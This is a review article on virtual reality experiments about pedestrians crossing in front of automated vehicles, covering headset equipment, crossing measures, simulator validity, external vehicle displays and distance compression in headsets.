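# Virtual reality in studies of pedestrians and automated vehicles: perceptual mismatch, simulator sickness and validity

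## What a virtual crossing study is and what it measures

In a virtual crossing study, people stand at the edge of a simulated road and decide whether to walk across as computer-generated vehicles approach. Many recent studies concern automated vehicles (AVs), which drive themselves for at least part of a trip and may have no attentive driver for a pedestrian to look at. *Virtually the same?* (Schneider and Bengler, 2020) surveyed 87 studies of pedestrians in virtual traffic from a single decade. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2021) found 31 studies from 2010 to 2020 that dealt with AVs. All 31 used a headset, which shows each eye its own image and updates the view as the head moves.

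Qi and Menozzi (2023), in *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality*, ran such an experiment at ETH Zurich. The participant wears a headset and sees a 7 m wide street with a green bus on the far side. A silver coupé with a roof sign reading "self-driving" starts 60 m away to the left and speeds up to about 35 km/h. On some trials it stops at the crossing, and on others it slows slightly and drives through. A video in the driver's seat shows a man who either watches the road or uses his phone. In one version of the task, the participant has to set off at the last moment they would still cross. The computer logs the positions of the car and pedestrian five times a second, and the participant rates how stressful each encounter was after it ends.

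### The equipment

Head-tracking sensors measure the position and rotation of the headset, and the computer redraws the street from that viewpoint, so a participant who leans out past a parked van can see the lane behind it. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, used a headset that refreshes its picture 90 times a second. Maruhn (2022) explains in *Revisiting Street Crossing Simulators* that cheap viewers built around a phone reliably track only rotation. Their users can look left and right, but stepping forward does not change the picture.

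The headset shows each eye the scene from a slightly different viewpoint. The difference between the two images gives an impression of depth and is most useful for nearby objects. To judge the distance of a car 50 m up the road, the participant relies more on cues that a flat photograph also contains, such as the car's apparent size and its height in the view.

Field of view is the part of the scene visible at once. Someone wearing a headset can look in any direction, but a car coming from the side can stay out of view until they turn their head. The HTC Vive Pro, for instance, has a nominal field of 110 degrees. Resolution limits how much detail of a distant car the headset can show. Maruhn describes a 2003 headset study of young pedestrians in which each eye had 640 by 480 pixels for a field of 60 degrees. A car 1.8 m wide and 100 m away would have been about a dozen pixels wide. The headset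 in the experiment by Ye and colleagues has 2448 by 2448 pixels per eye. If those span roughly 110 degrees, the same car is about 23 pixels wide, which is still coarse for judging whether it is slowing down.

Whether participants can walk across the virtual road depends on the size of the tracked area, the floor space in which the system can follow them. Lee, Uttley and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Pedestrians' Crossing Behaviour During Car Deceleration Using Wireless Head Mounted Display*, had a room of 13 by 9 m, more than enough for their single 3.5 m lane. Qi and Menozzi had only 4.1 m for a 7 m street, so they doubled the participant's movement in the direction of the crossing, making one metre of floor equal two metres of road. This is far more than the increase of about 22 per cent that people fail to notice, according to earlier work that Maruhn cites. Doubling also halves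 the number of steps in a crossing, so crossing times from this set-up cannot be treated as walking times on a real road. In other experiments, instead of walking across, participants steer a virtual figure with a hand controller, press a button, or take one step forward to signal that they would cross.

The main alternative to the headset is the CAVE, a room or corridor of large screens whose images follow the viewer's head position. People in a CAVE can see their own bodies. In a headset they see no body unless the researchers add an avatar, a computer-drawn body that copies their movements. Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021) built the same street in both devices for *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*. Their CAVE was a corridor of ten projection screens in which participants could walk up to 7 m while eight cameras tracked markers on a helmet. It showed both eyes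 the same image and had no projection on the floor, so a car dropped out of sight while it was directly in front of the participant. Their headset showed each eye a separate image and included an avatar. If the two groups behave differently, the cause could be the separate images for each eye, the missing floor projection, the way participants see their bodies or the field of view, and comparing the two devices alone cannot show which. Many other CAVEs give each eye its own image through shutter glasses, so this one does not represent them all.

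Immersion is what the technology delivers, and presence is the participant's response to it, the feeling of being in the virtual place. Presence sometimes shows in behaviour. When Qi and Menozzi tried out virtual collisions in a pilot, four of seven volunteers dodged so abruptly that they risked hitting a real wall or the experimenter. In the final version, the car vanished before contact. More often, researchers ask participants how present they felt. Ye and colleagues had participants rate statements such as "I feel like I am in the displayed scene" at the end of the session, and checked for nausea and eye strain every four trials with the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire (SSQ). A high presence score means that the place felt real, but a participant who feels entirely present on a virtual kerb can still misjudge how far away the car is.

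### The measures on one timeline

The task that Lee and colleagues used illustrates the common measures. After the participant presses a button, a white car and then a blue car approach from the right at the same speed. The participant crosses between them if it feels safe. The team varied the gap between the cars from 1 to 8 s and the speed from 25 to 35 mph, and gave each of 14 participants 144 trials.

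Suppose, with invented numbers, that both cars travel at 36 km/h (10 m/s) with a 5 s gap between them. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s.

| Clock | Event | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Rear of first car passes the crossing line; second car is 50 m away | Gap on offer: 5 s |
| 0.5 s | Pedestrian starts to cross; second car is 45 m away | Crossing initiation time: 0.5 s; time to arrival: 4.5 s |
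| 3.0 s | Pedestrian reaches the far side | Crossing time: 2.5 s |
| 5.0 s | Front of second car reaches the crossing line | Safety margin: 2.0 s |

Gap acceptance is the decision itself, to cross or not in the time between two vehicles or before one arrives. This pedestrian accepted a gap of 5 s. A single decision reveals little, so researchers present many gaps and fit a curve to the share that people accept. The usual choice is the logistic curve

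P(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(g − c)))

where g is the gap in seconds, P(g) the probability of crossing, b the steepness of the curve and c the critical gap, at which the pedestrian is as likely to cross as to wait. If people accept 14 per cent of 3 s gaps, 35 per cent of 4 s gaps, 65 per cent of 5 s gaps and 86 per cent of 6 s gaps, the critical gap is 4.5 s. A steeper curve would mean that they separate long gaps from short ones more sharply.

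Qi and Menozzi use "critical gap" differently, to mean the shortest time a pedestrian will accept, and they measured it as the distance from the car's bumper to the pedestrian at the last acceptable moment. They recorded positions five times a second, and a car at 35 km/h moves almost 2 m between readings, so each value is somewhat rough. The average accepted gap is a different quantity. In *Wait or cross?*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) showed 603 people a convoy of automated trucks in virtual reality and found that they let about five gaps pass before accepting one of 5.35 s on average. Such an average depends on the gaps offered. Someone who would accept 4 s but sees only gaps of 2 s and 6 s is recorded as accepting 6 s.

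Crossing initiation time is measured from a starting event that differs between studies. Lee and colleagues started timing when the rear of the first car cleared the crossing path, so a pedestrian who moves off while the car is still passing gets a negative time. A study with only one vehicle has to use another event, such as the onset of braking. The measured time also depends on which body part is tracked. Schneider and colleagues compared their simulators with a test track, where a light barrier registered the leg, while the CAVE tracked only the head. They estimated that the head lagged the leg by about 0.1 s and subtracted this from the CAVE times.

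The safety margin, also called post-encroachment time, also depends on when the count starts. Lee and colleagues counted from the moment the pedestrian finished crossing, but one can also count from the moment the pedestrian leaves the car's path. In the example above, with a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of the lane, the second method would give a margin of 2.6 s instead of 2.0 s for the same walk. In Schneider and colleagues' experiment nobody walked across, so they calculated the margin from each person's usual walking speed.

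On a real road, the margin also depends on what the driver does. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (2020) distinguishes the time gap when a pedestrian enters the road from the smaller gap when the pedestrian is about to leave the vehicle's path. The smaller gap had a median of 2.84 s, and drivers braked to keep it from shrinking further. When a virtual car always holds its speed, only the pedestrian can change the margin.

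### Displays on the vehicle and the vehicle's own movement

An external human-machine interface (eHMI) is a light, text or sound on the outside of a vehicle that signals to other road users what the vehicle is doing or will do. The virtual AV in *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026) has a round cyan light at the top of the windscreen to mark it as self-driving, a light strip on the bumper, and a display on the grille for text or symbols. Ye, Li and colleagues distinguish egocentric messages, which advise the pedestrian ("Walk", "Stop"), from allocentric messages, which describe the vehicle ("Braking", "Driving").

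Pedestrians also learn a good deal from how the vehicle moves. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, which tested this movement without an eHMI, the second car braked on half the trials, beginning 32.5 m from the crossing path and stopping 2.5 m short of the participant. Of the crossings on those trials, 51 per cent came before the braking began, 18 per cent while the car was slowing and 31 per cent after it had stopped. Lee and colleagues suggest that an eHMI might persuade more people to cross while the car is slowing instead of waiting for it to stop. Over the three blocks of trials, though, participants made this shift without one. A researcher who always showed the eHMI last could mistake this learning for an effect of the display.

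A study can separate the two sources of information, the display and the car's braking, only if it varies them independently. In 22 of the 31 studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed, the AV could either yield or drive on. In five, it slowed down on every trial, and a participant who notices this can cross without reading the display or watching the car. Most of the scenarios were also simple, with one pedestrian dealing with one vehicle at a time in 29 of the 31 studies.

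Newer experiments include more road users. Ye, Li and colleagues had 45 participants cross two lanes in which one AV might yield while the other did not. The misleading signals came mainly from yielding vehicles in the lane the pedestrian was not yet dealing with, and egocentric messages, such as "Walk", caused more misjudgements than allocentric ones. That makes sense, since "Walk" applies to only one lane without specifying which. In *You'll never walk alone*, Alam, Dey and colleagues (2026) placed a second pedestrian at the kerb beside each of their 50 participants.

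### Relative and absolute validity

Suppose a team tests a light on the front of an AV, once on a real road and once in a simulator. The figures, again invented, are crossing initiation times.

| | Without light | With light | Effect of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s earlier |
| Simulator | 2.0 s | 1.5 s | 0.5 s earlier |

The simulator has relative validity for this light because the light changes behaviour in the same direction as on the road. It lacks absolute validity because every crossing starts 1 s later in the simulator than on the road. Authors differ on what relative validity requires. Higuera de Frutos, Sáez Torner and Castro Malpica (2023), in *Validation of a driving simulator for speed research on two-lane rural roads*, require the variations to agree in order of magnitude as well as direction. If the light had saved 0.05 s in the simulator, the effect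 would have had the right direction but the wrong size, and a city using that result to decide whether such lights are worth their cost would be badly misinformed.

How much validity a study needs depends on its question. Whether people understand a symbol hardly depends on the street around them, and one study in Tran and colleagues' review showed eHMIs outside any traffic scene. A study testing whether light A gets people moving sooner than light B needs relative validity. Higuera de Frutos and colleagues report a common view among driving researchers that research needs relative validity but not absolute validity.

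That holds for comparisons, but researchers sometimes need an absolute value, such as how long a gap an AV must leave before people will step out, or how many seconds of warning a pedestrian needs. Engineers who test driving software against simulated pedestrians also need such values. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) compares models of such pedestrians by ten crossing patterns, including which gaps they accept and whether they retreat to the kerb after a tentative start. If a modeller took a critical gap from a simulator in which people are 1 s too cautious, the simulated pedestrians would wait where real ones step out, and the software would pass tests it should fail.

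Collision counts can mislead here because they depend on absolute values, even when they are used to compare conditions. In the table's example, the gap is 4 s and crossing takes 2.5 s. Without the light, the pedestrian on the road is across after 3.5 s, half a second before the car arrives, but the pedestrian in the simulator would not be across until 4.5 s and is hit. With the light, the simulator pedestrian gets across just as the car arrives. A researcher relying on the simulator would therefore credit the light with preventing a collision that would not have happened on the road.

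Validity also varies between measures on the same device. *Driving simulator validity*, a survey of driving research, found absolute validity for the choice of route but only relative validity for speed and steering within the lane. Results can differ even within one measure. Higuera de Frutos and colleagues compared speeds on six real curves with those in their simulator. The median speeds averaged 89.8 km/h on the road and 90.5 km/h in the simulator. But the speed that 85 per cent of drivers stay below was 105.3 km/h on the road and 113.3 km/h in the simulator, and slower drivers went more slowly in the simulator than on the road. The differences were not statistically significant, but with only six curves a test can easily miss a real difference. A road designer who cares about the fastest drivers would do well not to rely on the matching medians.

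Feldstein and Dyszak (2020), in *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, therefore advise researchers to validate a virtual environment for the question they are studying. A known error can sometimes be corrected. In the invented example, researchers could subtract 1 s from every simulator time. But someone would also have to run the experiment on a real road to know that the error is 1 s and that it stays the same at other speeds and for older pedestrians.

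## Why researchers simulate the encounter

Most of these researchers simulate the street to avoid endangering participants on a real one. Anyone who wants to find the shortest gap in traffic that people will accept has to offer some that are too short. A participant in a headset who misjudges a gap walks into a virtual car, but the same mistake on a road can kill.

Tran and colleagues add two practical reasons. A working automated prototype takes a lot of time and money to build, and regulations require a test driver who can take over. The driver adds to the expense and also interferes with the experiment, because many of these studies test how pedestrians behave when they see nobody at the wheel.

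Researchers also want the car to behave the same way for every participant. At 30 km/h a car covers 8.3 m each second, so a human driver who reacts 0.2 s late starts braking 1.7 m closer to the pedestrian. A simulated car starts braking at the same spot every time. Simulation can also produce, on demand, rare events that a roadside observer might wait months to film, such as a car that fails to stop in the rain while a truck hides it from view.

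Head tracking also records where participants move and which way they face, and some headsets track their eyes. In *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) measured how long each participant looked at a vehicle by adding up the frames in which the participant's gaze point fell within the area the vehicle covered in the image.

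Tran and colleagues, who reviewed 31 studies, also list easy replication as an advantage. In principle, one team can send another its whole virtual street as a file, but few of the studies came with public code, 18 did not report the width of the street, and many did not describe how the vehicle slowed down. Anyone repeating those experiments would have to guess at the braking, which is the cue pedestrians mostly rely on.

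A simulator also lets researchers test displays that nobody has built, because a display only has to be drawn. However, Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) warn in *From Visions to Reality* that light emission may differ between virtual reality and the road, which may affect how visible an eHMI is. For example, a display that works well in a headset could be hard to see in sunshine.

### What the other methods let people do

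The alternatives differ mainly in what the pedestrian gets to do and how much the researcher can arrange.

| Method | What the pedestrian does | What the researcher controls |
|---|---|---|
| Crash records | Has already been hit | Nothing |
| Roadside observation | Crosses in the course of an ordinary day | Where and when to watch |
| Survey or video | Answers questions, or responds to a film | Everything on the screen |
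| Wizard of Oz study | Meets a real vehicle, and sometimes crosses in front of it | The vehicle's appearance and, as far as the driver's skill allows, its movement |
| Test track | Faces a real vehicle on a closed road, often without crossing | Layout, speed and timing, within safe limits |
| Headset or CAVE | Walks, steps or steers across a simulated road | Every vehicle, the weather and the light |

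Crash records show where people get hurt. Che, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports*, cite British figures in which transport accounts for over 30 per cent of accidents in ports, often because a vehicle strikes a worker in a cargo yard. Such figures are a good reason to study ports, but they do not show how much time the worker thought they had to cross, and they leave out people who made the same misjudgement and crossed safely.

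Roadside observation also records pedestrians who cross safely. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* describes fieldwork by Pecchini and Giuliani, who watched deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians in city traffic. These pedestrians looked for the driver's eyes and used hand gestures to get vehicles to slow down or stop. This habit will fail when there is no driver, but the fieldwork could not show what the pedestrians would do instead, because every vehicle they met had a driver.

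Surveys and videos can show a driverless car to almost anyone with a screen. The same paper describes an online video survey in which Haimerl and colleagues compared eHMIs among people with and without intellectual disabilities. But people watching a video cannot lean out to see past an obstacle or cross the street. This may matter little for studies of opinions. Lau and colleagues tested light bands on video and then on a real vehicle, and both times people felt safer with a band that signalled yielding than with a steady band or none.

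In a Wizard of Oz study, pedestrians encounter a real vehicle that they believe is automated but that a hidden person drives. Researchers often do this on a test track, so the two methods overlap. Both involve a compromise between using a realistic urban speed and letting pedestrians cross, as two earlier experiments described by Lau and colleagues illustrate. In Dey and colleagues (2020), the vehicle braked hard, at up to 5.17 m/s², and the distances and braking rates imply that it started at about 50 km/h. Participants judged whether they would be willing to cross, but none of them crossed. Faas and colleagues (2020) did measure when people started to cross, but their vehicle approached at 30 km/h and stopped 7 m away.

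### A light band on a real van

Lau and colleagues had 43 people encounter a real van on a closed track at the German Aerospace Center in Braunschweig. The van, a silver Mercedes, had dark film over the windscreen and front side windows and a dummy antenna on the roof. A person drove it, but the team told participants that it drove itself and that a technical supervisor inside would intervene in an emergency. A cyan light band 166 cm long below the windscreen was either off, lit steadily to mark the van as automated, or pulsing slowly to signal that the van was yielding.

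The van approached at 30 km/h and stopped 7.5 m short of the participant's path. On some trials it braked early and gently, from 27.5 m away, and on others it braked later and harder, from 20 m. If the band pulsed, it always started when the van was 27.5 m away. Participants had to cross as soon as they recognised that the van was yielding. A lidar sensor, which measures distance with light, stood across the road and recorded when they set off.

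People set off an average of 1.52 s after the van began to brake when it showed the pulsing band, compared with 2.50 s with no light and 2.66 s with the steady band. They also felt safer while crossing with the pulsing band, rating their feeling of safety 6.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 with no light.

The response times for early and late braking cannot be compared directly, because on late-braking trials the clock started only when the van reached 20 m, 0.9 s after it passed 27.5 m. With the pulsing band, people set off after 1.96 s when the van braked early and after 1.08 s when it braked late. Adding 0.9 s to the late-braking time puts both at about 2 s after the band began to pulse, so participants were apparently responding to the light. With no light, the same correction shrinks the difference between early and late braking from 1.1 s to 0.2 s.

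Seven participants set off before the late-braking van had begun to slow down. They were safe because the driver always braked after the band pulsed. If a real AV's display had worked but its brakes had failed, those seven people would have been in its path.

The team had to design the experiment around the fact that people would walk in front of a van. The hardest braking was 2.77 m/s², about half the rate in the experiment by Dey and colleagues, because the team did not want to frighten anyone. On two of the eight trials the van drove through without stopping, and for ethical reasons the team told participants beforehand that this would happen. Nobody set off on those trials. Participants wore ear muffs so that they could not hear the electric van slowing down. The team had also explained the lights to them, and they had completed five practice trials. The result is good evidence of how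 fast prepared people respond to a signal they have been taught, but not of whether someone new to the light band would understand it on a busy street.

Each 90-minute session also produced only eight trials per person, whereas Lee and colleagues collected 144 trials from each participant using a virtual reality headset.

### What researchers have done with the freedom

Given a street in which they could stage anything, researchers have mostly staged a fine day with one car. Of the 31 studies that Tran and colleagues found, 18 compared an eHMI with no eHMI. Far fewer looked at the conditions in which a pedestrian might need one:

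| Feature of the scene | Studies out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Traffic from both directions | 3 |
| Automated and human-driven vehicles together | 2 |
| Night, rain and fog | 1 |
| Other pedestrians crossing alongside the participant | 1 |
| A crossing with traffic lights | 1 |
| A vehicle reversing | 0 |

Some simulations leave out other traffic for a good reason. If other traffic distracts the participant, the researcher cannot tell whether the display failed or the participant missed it. But a display that helps when there are no distractions may not help in traffic. Several participants in one of the reviewed studies raised the same worry, asking whether a vehicle that projects a crossing onto the road has taken account of vehicles in the other lanes.

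Nearly all of the simulated cars followed a script or a fixed rule. Only one study, by Camara and colleagues, used a car that continuously adjusted its driving to the participant's movements. A scripted car cannot negotiate with a pedestrian as a driver can, so most of these experiments measured how people respond to a decision that had already been made.

A wider review, *A Systematic Review of Virtual Reality Applications for Automated Driving*, covers 176 papers from 2009 to 2020, including work on drivers and passengers. The largest group, with 26 studies, dealt with user interface design. Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users accounted for 20 studies and eHMIs for 15. Researchers conducted 156 studies indoors, 10 outdoors and three in both settings.

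They also found that the participants were much alike. The average age was 29, about a third were women in the papers that reported sex, and 45 per cent of the studies recruited at universities. This is a serious limitation for research on crossing roads. Lau and colleagues cite Dommes and colleagues' finding that declining senses and cognition can lead older pedestrians to misjudge when a vehicle will arrive. An AV designed around the gaps that students accept could leave older pedestrians too little time to cross.

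Most of the studies also had a single session, so they captured people's first experience of something new. That experience can change quickly; in an experiment by Avsar and colleagues, which Lau and colleagues cite, participants understood a light band after at most three encounters. A person who passes driverless cars every morning may behave quite differently from one who has just put on a headset, and testing this would require repeated sessions over weeks.

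### Trucks, ports and pedestrians who cannot hear

Researchers are closing some of the gaps. The truck experiment by Ye and colleagues uses a one-way road with two lanes and no traffic lights. Two automated trucks in the near lane approach at 50 km/h and stop for the pedestrian. They hide an automated car approaching at the same speed in the far lane. In the worst version, it is raining and the car does not stop, so a pedestrian who crosses because the trucks have stopped walks out in front of it. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve this with a real car. In the virtual reality experiment, 54 people aged 20 to 29 each completed 11 trials, including this one, using a handheld controller to move.

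Ye and colleagues measured pedestrians' time advantage over a car in the far lane. If the car needs 3 s to reach the point where their paths cross and the pedestrian needs 1 s, the advantage is 2 s. When trucks replaced cars in the near lane, this advantage shrank by about 1.5 s. The researchers attribute 27 per cent of the loss to pedestrians reaching the far lane later, and the rest to the trucks blocking the view.

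The share attributed to the blocked view is inferred from the remainder. The trucks differed from the cars in braking and appearance, as well as in how much of the view they blocked. They were also 4 m wide, compared with about 2.5 m for ordinary trucks, so they probably hid more of the far lane than real trucks would. The direction of the result is believable, but road authorities should not use the 1.5 s figure.

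Ye and colleagues then tried three warnings in the worst version. One displayed the words "Caution blind spot" on the near truck, another projected the same words onto the road ahead of the hidden car, and the third was a three-second alarm. All three made people rate the crossing as more dangerous. The message on the truck also made them wait 1.2 s longer before entering the first lane, but only the projection improved their measured safety margins. Ye and colleagues suggest that the projection showed people where the danger was, while the message on the truck drew their attention to the truck.

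The projection added about a quarter of a second to the head start in the far lane, which is small compared with the time lost because of the trucks. It also worked on a virtual road where the words were always legible. Researchers would need to test a real projector in the rain to find out whether the words would be legible on wet asphalt.

In the port study by Che and colleagues, 33 participants crossed a 10 m road between stacks of containers while a convoy of 11 automated vehicles drove past. The team varied the weather, the time of day, the size of the vehicles and whether containers blocked the view. On some trials a countdown gave participants 40 s to cross, with a sound every 10 s. Hurrying workers across a foggy yard in front of real trucks would risk causing the accidents that the research is meant to prevent.

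People accepted longer gaps in front of large trucks and shorter ones under time pressure. Time pressure had the largest effect on gap acceptance of all the factors, but part of that effect may come from the design. The ten gaps grew from 3 s to 8 s, with a few shorter ones mixed in. The first nine add up to 45 s, so in trials with time pressure, the 8 s gap opened only after the deadline. Even a calm participant waiting for the longest gap could not have used it in those trials. A convoy with long and short gaps in random order would separate the effect of feeling rushed from the effect of having no longer gap available in time.

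The vehicles' detection range was also a modelling decision. Each vehicle began to brake once the pedestrian was within a set distance, from 9 m on a sunny day down to 5 m on a foggy night. Che and colleagues obtained these distances by finding how far away people in the headset could still read a printed chart, so the range of the vehicles' sensors depended on the sharpness of the headset screen. Real automated vehicles may carry radar or lidar and can detect a person from much further away than anyone can read small print. The safety margins in the port study are therefore specific to trucks with these short detection ranges. The effects of fog and containers on people's sense of danger depend less on the detection range.

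Deaf and hard-of-hearing people were missing from eHMI research until *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*. The research team began with focus groups of deaf and hard-of-hearing people, researchers and designers, then tested 32 people, half of them deaf or hard of hearing, in virtual reality headsets. The automated vehicle showed no display, a light, a light with text or a light with a symbol, each with and without speech. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants looked at the vehicle for longer than hearing participants. Across the sample, both displays and speech increased trust and made people feel safer, but participants stepped into the road sooner only with the displays.

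Researchers could stage part of the encounter on a track with a careful driver, but a participant might misread an unfamiliar display and be put in danger. The sound of the car may still warn a hearing pedestrian in time, but a deaf pedestrian would not hear it. Lau and colleagues' participants, who wore ear muffs, were in a somewhat similar position.

### Are automated vehicles still out of reach?

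*A Systematic Review of Virtual Reality Applications for Automated Driving* gives the limited availability of highly automated vehicles as one reason for simulating them. That reason is weaker now, because researchers in some places can observe how people behave around real automated vehicles. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, and driverless taxis have since appeared in other American cities and in China. Che and colleagues report that unmanned vehicles work near ground staff at the Chinese ports of Meishan and Mawan, and that a Dutch terminal tested autonomous tractors among other trucks and pedestrians in 2022.

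For ordinary cars on ordinary streets, this means researchers no longer have a good reason to rely on simulation alone. They can watch real traffic to see how long people wait in front of a driverless taxi, whether they still look for a driver, and whether they start to take advantage of the taxi once they have learned that it stops for them. That last change takes months of living with the vehicles, so a single session in a headset cannot reproduce it.

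Researchers who observe automated taxis on the street still cannot run experiments with them, because the operating company decides how the cars brake and what they display. To test a light band, a researcher needs the same car to yield many times, with the light on and with it off, in front of comparable people. To test the effect of a wrong display, the car has to signal that it is yielding and then drive on, which no operator has a reason to allow around the public. Researchers now have reason to use simulation mostly because of danger and the need for control, and much less because automated vehicles are scarce.

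Access to people can be as much of an obstacle as access to vehicles. Che and colleagues wanted to know how port workers behave around automated trucks, which were already running in Chinese ports. They could not reach the workers, so they recruited from a university instead. Almost three quarters of their participants had at least some background in maritime studies or transport.

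## Perception experiments: how far away things look in a headset

People wearing a headset usually judge virtual objects to be closer than the designers placed them. Researchers have documented this effect, called distance compression, since the 1990s, mostly in rooms, corridors and fields without traffic. It matters for crossing studies because pedestrians have to judge how far away the car is and how wide the road is. A participant who misjudges either one is basing the decision to cross on distances that differ from those the researchers set.

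### How people judge distance

The image on the retina is flat, so people judge distance using several cues, each useful over a limited range. *The perception of egocentric distances in Virtual Environments* (Renner, Velichkovsky and Helmert, 2013) describes these ranges, drawing on earlier work by Cutting and Vishton.

| Cue | How it works | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | The lens of the eye changes shape | Up to 2 or 3 m |
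| Convergence | The eyes turn inward to look at something close | Up to 2 or 3 m |
| Binocular disparity | Each eye receives a slightly different image | Best close by, weaker with distance |
| Motion parallax | Near objects shift more than far ones when the observer moves | Mainly the first few metres |
| Familiar size | An object of known size takes up less of the view when it is further away | Any distance |
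| Angle down to the ground | The further away a point on the ground is, the closer it appears to the horizon | From about 2 m, weaker with distance |

Several of these cues mainly show which of two things is further away. Creem-Regehr, Stefanucci and Bodenheimer (2022) point out in *Perceiving distance in virtual reality* that few cues give an absolute distance beyond about 3 m. Familiar size does, provided that the object is the usual size. Participants can therefore judge the distance of an ordinary hatchback more easily than that of a driverless shuttle whose shape they have never seen.

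The angle down to the ground also gives an absolute distance, because people know roughly how high their own eyes are. If h is eye height and θ is the angle between the horizon and the spot where a tyre touches the road, the distance d to that spot is

d = h cot θ

For someone whose eyes are 1.6 m above the ground, a point on the ground 5 m away is 17.7 degrees below the horizon, and one 6 m away is 14.9 degrees below it. The difference of 2.8 degrees is easy to see. Between 50 m and 60 m, the angle changes by only 0.3 degrees, which is roughly seven pixels in the headset that Ye, Li and colleagues used.

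Binocular disparity is even less useful at that range. For a viewer whose eyes are 63 mm apart, moving a car from 50 m to 60 m away changes the difference between the two images by about a quarter of a pixel.

### Why the screen's fixed focus matters little for a distant car

On a real street, someone who looks from a distant car to a phone 40 cm away turns both eyes inward (convergence) and refocuses at the same time. In a headset, the lenses make the screen appear at one fixed distance. *Perceptual Sensitivity to Stereo Geometry Errors in Head-Mounted Displays* (Zhu, Burlingham and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.3 m as a distance close to that of most modern headsets. With that focal distance, a participant looking at a virtual phone 40 cm away converges at 40 cm but has to focus at 1.3 m to see it clearly.

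This conflict can change how far away things look when there are few other distance cues. Renner and colleagues describe an experiment by Bingham and colleagues in which people reached for a sphere covered in glowing dots against a dark background. Participants gave shorter distance estimates when they wore glasses that shortened the focal distance.

When a participant looks at a virtual car 50 m away, their eyes point almost straight ahead but still focus at 1.3 m, so the conflict remains. But focus gives people almost no information about distance at that range, and the lane markings and parked cars on a street are better cues. The mismatch may still tire their eyes, which affects comfort more than distance perception.

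### Walking with closed eyes and naming a number

Researchers cannot directly observe how far away something looks to a participant, so they infer it from the participant's response to a task. In blind walking, the most common task, the participant looks at a target on the floor, closes their eyes and walks to where they think it was. In verbal estimation, they state the distance in metres or feet.

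Blind walking and verbal estimates give different results even without a headset. *Distance Estimation in Virtual Reality* reports that people in well-lit real surroundings can walk blind to targets up to 20 or 25 m away without systematic error, although some studies have found a small shortfall. Renner and colleagues report that verbal estimates in real surroundings are about 80 per cent of the true distance. If people in a headset walk only 75 per cent of the true distance, the headset is therefore probably responsible for the shortfall, whereas a verbal estimate of 75 per cent might have been nearly the same without it.

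A verbal estimate depends on the participant's idea of a metre, while blind walking depends on a learned link between what they see and how many steps it takes to reach it. Psychologists disagree about whether the two tasks use separate representations of space or a single perceived distance that people convert into words and steps with different errors. Either way, a change to the scene can affect one measure and not the other. In a study reviewed by Renner and colleagues, Kunz and colleagues found that better graphics made verbal estimates more accurate but did not affect blind walking.

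Some tasks produce large errors in real rooms as well as in headsets. Peer and Ponto asked people to imagine walking to a target and to time the imagined walk. *Measuring egocentric distance perception in virtual reality* (Maruhn, Schneider and Bengler, 2019) reports that these estimates fell short by more than 40 per cent in headsets, but were also poor in the real room. Without the real room for comparison, a researcher would have attributed the whole error to the headset.

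### From 50 to 82 per cent

Researchers usually express compression as the estimated distance divided by the modelled distance. Creem-Regehr and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Thompson and colleagues in which people in a headset judged distances at about 50 per cent of their modelled length, compared with nearly 100 per cent in the matching real building. Renner and colleagues calculated an average of 74 per cent from work published between 1993 and 2012. In *Distance Perception in Virtual Reality*, Kelly (2023) pooled results from different headsets and found an average of about 82 per cent for the newest ones.

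Progress was less steady than it looks from these three figures. Thompson and colleagues used triangulated walking, in which participants set off at an angle to the target and then turn towards where they think it is. In Renner and colleagues' review, the three headset results from triangulated walking average 48 per cent, while the 24 from blind walking average 73 per cent. Much of the apparent improvement from 50 to 74 per cent therefore comes from the choice of task. The review's overall average also covers only the 30 of its 78 articles that stated a percentage.

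The rise from 74 to 82 per cent is easier to attribute to the hardware, because newer headsets also gave more accurate results when researchers compared them directly with older ones. Even so, at 82 per cent, a target modelled at 5 m looks about 4.1 m away.

### The Quest and Quest 2 against a real classroom

*Distance Perception in the Oculus Quest and Oculus Quest 2* reports an experiment at Iowa State University with two of the most popular consumer headsets of their time. The researchers built a virtual copy of a university classroom, using photographs of its surfaces. Of the 93 students they recruited, 30 judged distances in the real classroom, 31 in the Quest and 32 in the Quest 2.

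The target was a flat red square, 18 cm wide, on the floor. It appeared 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 m away, three times at each distance for each task. In blind walking, participants looked at it for five seconds and then walked to it with their eyes closed while the headset showed a black screen. For the verbal task, the researchers first showed everyone pieces of tape marking one foot and one metre. The virtual classroom had no avatar, and virtual objects cast no shadows.

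| Task | Real classroom | Quest | Quest 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind walking | 88% | 68% | 70% |
| Verbal estimate | 94% | 82% | 75% |

Participants judged distances to be shorter in both headsets than in the real room, and the differences between the two headsets were not statistically significant. Across both headsets and both tasks, estimates averaged 74 per cent of the actual distance, the same as in Renner and colleagues' review of much older equipment.

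The 88 per cent in the real classroom is lower than blind walking usually gives, and the way the researchers measured distance may explain why. Participants started with their toes on a strip of tape, and a laser at the starting point measured the distance to the heel of their shoe. If the researchers measured from the tape and did not correct for shoe length, they would have recorded someone who stopped with their toes exactly on the target as a shoe's length short. For a 27 cm shoe, this error would average 12 per cent over the five distances, which is the entire shortfall in the real classroom. The same error would apply in the headsets, so it cannot explain the gap of about 20 percentage points between the real and virtual classrooms.

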